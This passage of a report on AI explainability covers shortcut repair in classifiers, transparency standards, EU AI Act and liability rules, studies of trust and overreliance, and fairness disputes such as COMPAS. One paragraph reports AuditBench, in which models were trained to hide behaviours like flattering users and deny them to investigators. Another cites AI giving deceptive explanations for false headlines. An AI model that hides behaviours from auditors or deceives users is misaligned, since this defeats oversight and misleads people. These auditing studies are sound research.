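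*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, also reports that such tools give AI investigators no clear gains, but it relies on work by Karvonen's team, so it isn't independent confirmation. The tools did better in earlier tests, which used models trained to hide a particular behaviour. For everyday mistakes, an engineer with access to the model can simply run the edited prompts. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

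### Repairing the model

Explanations can help remove a shortcut once somebody has found it. In the experiment with online posts, Ribeiro and colleagues asked the paid workers to mark words in the explanations that a classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. The workers needed about 11 minutes in all to produce a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

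Image classifiers are harder to repair than text classifiers, because a background is harder to delete than a word. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing image classifiers, three of which use explanations. The most successful, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts by altering a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A "teacher", who may be a human expert or a reliable model, then judges whether the right answer has changed too. For example, a classifier might rely on a watermark to detect smiles. If the alteration only darkened the watermark, the person still isn't smiling, so the altered picture is added to the training data with its old label. After enough such pictures are added, the watermark no longer predicts the label.

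The table gives results for four of the nine test cases. The accuracy figures give the same weight to rare combinations, such as a smile with a faint watermark, as to common ones.

| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best method without explanations | Best method with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; shortcut: background | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; shortcut: watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
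| Blond hair; shortcut: gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tissue slides; shortcut: colour cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

Methods that use explanations came first in eight of the nine cases. Bender helped to invent the winning method, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

Four of the five methods require knowing which training pictures contain the shortcut. The study looked for these pictures with SpRAy, a tool that sorts saliency maps into groups, but it worked reliably only for the plain squares. For blond hair, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour and never found the gender shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation avoids this problem but needs a teacher who knows the right answers, which for tissue slides might mean paying a pathologist.

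An engineer may also be unable to tell whether a repair has worked. In most of the tests, the data reserved for checking contained only two pictures of each rare combination. On the tissue slides in the table, counterfactual knowledge distillation left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. With only two pictures to check, an engineer could easily have missed this drop and documented the repair as harmless.

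Checking the data before training can prevent some of these problems, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software for doing so. The paper reports that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of radiology models fit for clinical use, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason. A routine check of where the X-rays came from would have shown, without explaining a model, that every COVID image in the early collections came from a different source than the other images.

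### What the standards require

For explanation to become an industrial procedure, companies need an agreed description of what to do and how an inspector can check it. Three documents from international standards bodies come closest to providing one.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, with separate definitions for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. At a low level, users get a manual. At a higher level, they can ask the system why it just did something, and at a higher level still, what it would do in a situation they describe.

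ISO/IEC TS 6254 is about explanation itself. ISO (2025) lists it as a Technical Specification, a document for subjects where experts aren't yet ready to agree on a full International Standard. According to BSI's *Information technology artificial intelligence objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, the specification describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on which ones suit which objectives throughout a system's life.

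ISO/IEC 12792 sorts the information people may want about an AI system into common categories, so that suppliers and customers can mean the same thing by "transparent".

| Document | Status | What an inspector can check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard, 2021 edition | Whether the system has the functions that a level requires | Which level a product needs, and whether its explanations are true |
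| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Technical Specification, September 2025 | Very little, because it offers guidance | Which method to use, and whether it works |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | International Standard, 2025 | Whether the supplier has covered each category | Whether the information is good enough |

An inspector can easily confirm that a system has an explanation function, that a log exists or that a surrogate reaches a certain fidelity. Confirming that an explanation is faithful is much harder. The wolf classifier could have provided a well-formatted explanation of every prediction while detecting only snow. Whether conforming to a product standard makes customers trust a product is a separate question.

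### The duties of providers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, rather than the deployer, which uses it.

- **Article 11** requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and its performance.
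- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life.
- **Article 13** requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.

Article 14 covers human oversight. None of these provisions specifies a method of explanation or how faithful an explanation must be. That detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

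The standards are late. In a March briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2026) listed missing standards, guidance and compliance tools among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that such tools were available, with a final deadline in any case. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that postponement would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros a year.

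The law adopted in July requires providers to comply from fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready.

Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes two other rules that affect how much documentation companies will produce. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form of technical documentation, and the July amendments extend this to somewhat larger firms. A provider may also decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because the system only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must then register the system in an EU database, but doesn't have to produce the documentation described above.

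### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

While the standards are missing, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer companies a way to choose a method. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A lawyer on the team worked out which qualities each provision demands. For each group, the score is

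group score = Σ (λ × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a quality that the law requires, 0.75 for one that it merely favours and 0.5 for one that it partly requires. The overall score is the average of the group scores. A method gets no score if it is the wrong kind for the provision. LIME, for example, explains single decisions, so it can't serve for Article 11, which calls for an account of the whole system.

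For example, SHAP scores 0.76 for Article 11, the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and level of detail. Its faithfulness ratings of 5, 5 and 3 give 0.87, its two robustness ratings of 4 give 0.80, and its rating of 3 for level of detail gives 0.60.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76 | RuleSHAP 0.73 | PDP 0.70 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84 | RuleSHAP 0.70 | PDP 0.65 |
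| Article 86, on explaining decisions to the people concerned | SHAP 0.80 | Anchors 0.68 | RuleSHAP 0.67 |

RuleSHAP extracts rules using SHAP values. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the model's average output changes with one feature.

Sovrano and colleagues warn, with good reason, that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The formula lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers read the article as requiring. A method with the worst rating on everything also still scores 0.2.

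The ratings are the weakest part. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. They gave SHAP full marks for two of the three aspects of faithfulness, at least when it is calculated exactly, which is hard to reconcile with SHAP's low scores in the tests by Piaggesi and colleagues. The ranking barely changed when Sovrano and colleagues varied λ by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings.

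### Who has to prove what after an accident

Pedreschi and colleagues gave no details of how explanation would help companies manage liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes the question more pressing because it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies, through member states' national laws, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

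An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. For a neural network, this could mean explaining the inner workings of a system that its makers may not understand. The directive eases the burden of proof in two ways.

A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. These rules give people who sue a kind of right to explanation.

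The court must also presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a person may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

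A patient's pneumonia might go untreated because a model had learned to read the letters on X-rays. If the patient sues, the maker can defend itself with records showing that it tested for such shortcuts and removed them. But if the records show that its engineers saw the problem in a saliency map and did nothing, the patient can use them as evidence. Explanation therefore reduces a company's liability only if the company acts on what it finds. A maker that chose not to look, to avoid creating such records, would have little evidence with which to rebut a presumption, and the AI Act's documentation duties should make that choice riskier once they apply.

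The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. It therefore doesn't help a loan applicant whom a lender rejected because of somebody else's default.

Liability for a defective product falls mainly on its manufacturer, while the duty to explain a decision often falls on the company that used the system. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that this company often lacks the evidence it needs. A decision may depend on a model from one supplier, software from another, and the company's own data and rules. The company's records often show the inputs and outputs of an AI service but leave out the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved, and the thresholds applied afterwards. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a bank tested in spring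 may behave differently by autumn.

Article 12 should help, because it requires providers to build logging into high-risk systems. But the Act only requires deployers to keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. CK's dispute over a phone contract lasted more than five years, so a deployer that expects to explain its decisions would do better to demand version records and longer storage in its contracts with suppliers.

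### What developers of the largest models document

Companies that build the most capable language models mostly document how the models behave. They usually publish a system card with each new model, a long report on what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how it behaved in safety tests. Some system cards include research on the model's internal workings, but they don't explain individual answers.

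Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the US government to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines put into practice voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The reported terms concern who checks a company and don't mention explaining a model's outputs.

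An auditor may not need explanations to find a problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using the best prompting tool, in which another model writes many openings of texts for the tested model to continue.

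Tools that read the models' internals helped with only some models, and none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence, but the investigator didn't use it or couldn't separate it from the noise. The investigator was a small, inexpensive model, and a stronger one might do better. But the scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses in each run and needed only one to be correct. Even so, with the best tool it missed the hidden behaviour in about four runs out of ten.

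## Trust: when explanations help people rely on AI correctly

If an audit misses a model's hidden behaviour, customers who trust the model because it passed are worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. The greater trust that Pedreschi and colleagues hoped for is therefore good only if the products are trustworthy.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines roughly as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as a doctor accepting a system's diagnosis. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as how often its diagnoses are right.

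How much people trust advice often differs from how much they rely on it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, yet inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate regardless of its label.

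Lee and See want trust to match what a system can do, which they call calibration, and to rise and fall with the system's ability, which they call resolution. A doctor who knows that a system is right 80% of the time is well calibrated overall, but she still doesn't know whether to believe it about a particular patient. An explanation of a single decision is supposed to help her judge that.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a patient trusts an accurate diagnostic system because its screen looks professional, his trust is unwarranted, because he would trust the system just as much if its accuracy halved. They also argue that people trust a system to do something in particular, such as give accurate answers or treat men and women alike, so an explanation may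 justify trust in one respect and not in another.

### Thirty disagreements

An invented example shows how explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI and make decisions worse. A person and an AI disagree on 30 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, so the person's first answer is right in the other 10. The person then decides whether to switch to the AI's answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
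|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 cases) | 12 | 15 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 4 | 9 |
| All switches | 16 | 24 |
| Right answers in the end | 12 + 6 = 18 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

Two rates describe what happened:

correct reliance = (switches when the AI is right) ÷ (disagreements in which the AI is right)

overreliance = (switches when the AI is wrong) ÷ (disagreements in which the AI is wrong)

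With explanations, the person follows the AI more often when it is right (correct reliance rises from 60% to 75%), but also when it is wrong (overreliance rises from 40% to 90%). As a result, they now follow it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A good explanation would raise correct reliance and lower overreliance.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right:

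change in right answers = 20 × (change in correct reliance) − 10 × (change in overreliance)

In the example, this is 20 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.50 = −2. If the explanations had instead only made the person more compliant, raising both rates by 10 percentage points, the person would have gained two right answers and lost one. An experimenter might then have reported that explanations improve decisions. But following the AI every time would have done even better, with 20 right answers. So when an AI is much better than the people it advises, higher accuracy is poor evidence that an explanation helped them judge the AI's advice.

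### Clear models and apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model they could read in full. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,800 people for the four experiments, which are among the most careful on this subject.

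The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that used two facts about each apartment, some had one that used eight, and a comparison group had no model. Half of those with a model saw its formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour for those apartments had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

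People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-fact black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula, and therefore the reason for the mistake, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

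The third and fourth experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth, they warned half of the 800 participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, showing the formula had no significant effect.

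The harm from showing the formula seems real but easy to prevent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases and hiding a model's details until someone asks for them. They tested laypeople with one kind of model, and an experienced estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning.

### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies in favour of explanations had mostly used AI systems that were much better than their users. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, and the AI 87.0%. People with the AI's help reached 74.6%, so explanations could raise their accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often.

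Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer law school entrance exam questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions right. Participants could earn a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy on the reviews, which they couldn't do by always following it.

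Every participant with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short arguments for the exam questions. Comparing explanations with confidence scores matters because a score is much easier to produce and takes a second to read.

On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. When an explanation of the answer was added, they scored 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on any of the tasks. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

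Book reviews were a partial exception. There, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were easy to see, and the researchers think participants may have learned to discount the AI after noticing a few.

They also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which argued for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy didn't rise significantly.

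### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

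Three designs put an obstacle between the person and the suggestion:

- In "on demand", the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- In "update", the person first had to decide alone and could then revise the answer.
- In "wait", the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

People overrelied on the AI significantly less with these designs than with explanations that appeared immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without the AI.

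But the designs that reduced overreliance most were the ones participants liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably choose badly. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the obstacles also made people follow the AI less when it was right. In the example of 30 disagreements, that would lower both rates, and accuracy might not improve.

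The third apartment experiment fits the idea behind "update", because people who had already committed to an estimate caught the model's mistakes equally well whether or not they saw its formula. But participants gave all their estimates before encountering the model, which few workplaces could require.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different account of overreliance, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To check the AI's argument on an exam question, for example, a person still has to read the passage and reason about it.

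Five studies with a total of 731 participants tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the error.

- **Harder tasks.** In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced overreliance and also improved accuracy, because solving such a maze alone takes much longer than checking a path.
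- **Harder explanations.** When the AI described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path turned blue after going through a wall, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the figure is a rough one.
- **Higher stakes.** People overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

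These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about loan decisions or medical diagnoses, because people can see that a path through a maze is wrong by following it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, argued in 2023 that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't.

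This seems right, and it explains why a faithful explanation may not help. A loan officer who learns the exact rule on age and income that led a model to refuse the 22-year-old clerk still can't tell from it whether he would repay. But a doctor who learns that the pneumonia model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk knows enough medicine to recognise the mistake.

### Health workers and a heart attack warning

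The Pisa group ran its own experiment on medical advice. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Participants read two patients' histories and estimated each patient's chance of soon having a heart attack. For each patient, a system then predicted a heart attack, and the participant gave a second estimate. For one patient, the system also showed which past conditions had influenced its prediction and which conditions absent from the history would have changed it.

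The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |F − I| ÷ |A − I|

I is the person's initial estimate, F is the final one and A is the system's advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The system's prediction counted as 100%, so a nurse who moved from 40% to 58.6% would have a weight of 18.6 ÷ 60 = 0.31.

That was the median with an explanation. Without one, the median was 0, so at least half of the participants didn't change their estimates. The difference is statistically significant and large for such a small study.

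But participants didn't say they trusted the explained system more, and they weren't significantly more confident in their second estimates or more willing to use the system. Most were dissatisfied with the explanation, although slightly more than half had asked for one when they saw the prediction alone. One doctor said it made deciding "more of a lengthy and arduous process". The explanation therefore changed what participants did without improving their opinion of the system, and even those who thought the explanation was poor followed it.

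That is good only if the advice is right. The researchers had chosen only patients for whom it was, so they could observe correct reliance but not overreliance. An explanation that makes nurses follow any prediction more closely would have produced the same result. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might reflect a general tendency to overrely on automation.

The study is the main published support for the project's claim to have tested trust with clinicians, although its 28 participants are a small share of the health professionals reported on CORDIS. The group later redesigned the interface with users' help. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues argue that presenting an explanation has received far less attention than extracting one.

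### What hundreds of experiments found

Experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is a better guide to the usual effect than any single experiment. Two meta-analyses by the same team compare people using AI help to people alone and to the AI alone. Both express differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 is usually called medium-sized.

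Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
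| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanations | No significant effect | Associated with larger gains over people alone |

People with AI help usually did better than people without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 2026 analysis bases the second comparison on only 54 of its 451 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI performed by itself.

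After the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on who does which part of a task. They found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment they discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at judging when advice about it is wrong. If so, people and AI together will outperform both less often as AI improves.

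The 2026 analysis links explanations to gains over people working alone. This is the most encouraging result for the Pisa group's hopes, and it comes from recent systems. But explanations can produce such gains by making people follow an AI that is better than they are. The researchers also tested many experimental features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that studies with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. They call for controlled experiments to settle the matter. The combined results also don't show what happens over years, when long use may also erode people's skills.

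A different meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combined 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis describe this as moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use. In a simple linear model, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

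A weak correlation between explanations and trust is disappointing only if the goal is to increase trust. Explanations that reveal faults in bad systems should lower people's trust in them, so a strong positive correlation across good and bad systems alike would be worrying. Atf and Lewis draw a similar conclusion and advise designers to make systems trustworthy first, even if users don't trust them immediately. Their data can't show whether users' trust was calibrated, because that would require knowing how good each system was.

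### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the experiments above were mostly highlights, rules or numbers, which a reader could find confusing. A language model writes a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. That explanation may also leave out what produced the answer, so a reader who finds it reasonable has learned little about whether to rely on the answer.

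Doctors also seem prone to relying too much on AI advice that comes with a written explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested AI advice on chest X-rays with 85 people working in healthcare, comparing written explanations, saliency maps and a combination of both. Some of the advice and some of the explanations contained errors. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it. A map points to a place on the image that a doctor can inspect, so this result fits the argument that explanations help when people can check them.

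Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on answers that came with a supporting explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. But a contradiction can warn readers only if the model produces one, and better models may make mistakes without contradicting themselves.

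Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound unsure when the model was unsure, people's estimates came closer to the answers' actual accuracy. The experiment used models that are now old, but the remedy doesn't depend on a particular model, as long as the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

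People can also use explanations to deceive. In 2025 Danry and colleagues reported that people were more likely to believe a false news headline when an AI gave a deceptive explanation for calling it true than when it only called it true. Explanations with obvious logical faults persuaded people less, which gives some protection against clumsy deception but not against well-argued falsehoods.

For product designers, these findings favour plain statements of doubt and sources that users can open over longer explanations. Users' preferences are again a poor guide, since participants in Bansal's experiments preferred the adaptive explanations that experts had written, even though these explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate.

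### Whether companies and consumers trust AI more

Public trust has not grown the way the 2018 list predicted. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried.

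American opinion moved in the same direction. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021.

These surveys don't show that explanations failed to build trust, because they cover AI in general and most respondents have probably never received a proper explanation of an automated decision. The international documents on explainability and transparency date only from 2025, so companies have had little time to apply them. People in Britain, at least, seem to want more than information. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

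Employees' use of AI suggests that falling trust is not a sign of better calibration, though it could be if people who use AI every day have noticed its mistakes. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Companies whose staff work this way depend on AI much more than opinion surveys would suggest, and explanations can't help employees who don't read them.

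## Checking a system against human values

People who use AI without checking its answers rely on someone else to check the system. Pedreschi and colleagues thought that explanation would help with this check too, by "aligning the algorithms with human values and expectations". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend.

Their paper doesn't explain how this would work, but the check must take at least four steps. Somebody states a value in a form that others can check, explains what the system does, compares the two, and repairs the system where they differ. At St George's this was fairly easy. British law already prohibited racial discrimination, the program's written rules took points off for non-European names, and the school could change its procedure. Most systems are harder to check, because people disagree about what the value requires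 or because nobody can read the rules.

### From postcodes to a rule about minorities

Pedreschi and colleagues were mainly concerned with the value of equal treatment. Some of them had been developing ways to detect discrimination in data since 2008. One of their examples is Amazon, which in 2016 used software to choose where to offer free same-day delivery. The software left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them.

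An investigator who explains such software one decision at a time might get this rule:

ZIP = c → free delivery = no

The rule doesn't mention minorities. But public statistics may supply a second one:

ZIP = c → minority neighbourhood = yes

If enough postcodes follow the same pattern, the investigator can combine the two kinds of rule into a general one:

minority neighbourhood = yes → free delivery = no

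One postcode proves very little, so the general rule needs numbers. An invented city with ten postcodes shows how to get them.

| | Few subscribers | Many subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Minority neighbourhoods | 3, none with free delivery | 1, with free delivery |
| Other neighbourhoods | 1, without free delivery | 5, all with free delivery |

The confidence of a rule A → B is the share of cases fitting A that also fit B. Three of the four minority neighbourhoods have no free delivery, so the general rule has a confidence of 75%. For the other neighbourhoods the figure is one in six, or 17%. A related measure, lift, compares the rule with what chance would produce:

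lift = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.3 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 1.9

Minority neighbourhoods therefore go without free delivery almost twice as often as neighbourhoods in the city as a whole.

The table also supports, with 100% confidence, a different rule that the company doesn't deliver free where it has few subscribers. Among postcodes with few subscribers, the type of neighbourhood makes no difference. The rule about minorities is accurate about what happens to them, but not about how this program decides. This is why Pedreschi and colleagues want limits on a general rule's "causal validity" as well as its confidence.

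Amazon made this kind of defence, saying that it considered things like the number of Prime members in an area and didn't know its customers' race. After press coverage, it extended the service to neighbourhoods it had left out, including Roxbury in Boston.

Even with a better explanation, the two sides would still disagree about whether the program in the invented city discriminates. It does not if discrimination only means treating people differently because of their race. But if discrimination also includes rules that harm one group more than others without good reason, somebody has to decide whether subscriber numbers are a good enough reason. European and American law recognise both ideas in areas such as employment. The explanation still helps, because it shows both sides that they should be arguing about subscriber numbers.

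### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a harder case. Pedreschi and colleagues write that ProPublica journalists showed that the score had "a strong ethnic bias", because among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black people as high risk twice as often as white people.

ProPublica's 2016 analysis used records from Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because a high rating corresponded to a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica's figures support both its criticism and Northpointe's reply. "Higher risk" here combines the medium and high ratings, and a new offence means one recorded within two years.

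| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new offence | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new offence | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new offence | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new offence, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Each side was using a different definition of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard set out the main ones, with Ŷ as the prediction, Y as what actually happened, and a and b as two groups:

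- **Statistical parity** requires the same share of each group to get the prediction: P(Ŷ = 1 | a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | b).
- **Equalized odds** requires the same error rates among people with the same outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | b, Y = y). ProPublica's complaint was of this kind.
- **Predictive parity** requires the prediction to be right equally often: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, b). Northpointe's defence relied on this one.

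Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why no repair could satisfy everybody. For any group,

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

- f is the share of people without a new offence whom the score rates as higher risk.
- p is the share of the group who have a new offence.
- v is the share of people rated higher risk who have a new offence.
- m is the share of people with a new offence whom the score misses.

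Suppose an engineer repaired COMPAS so that, in both groups, 60% of the defendants it flagged as high-risk reoffended and it missed 40% of those who reoffended. Since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend, the score would wrongly flag 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white defendants who did not. The engineer could make these two error rates equal only by letting the 60% or the 40% figure differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the score makes no mistakes or if both groups reoffend at the same rate, and neither is likely.

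Even p is open to dispute, because it counts only recorded offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, the figure of 51% is too high, and so is the apparent accuracy of the score for Black defendants. Explaining the scoring formula would not reveal this, because the error comes from how the police made the records.

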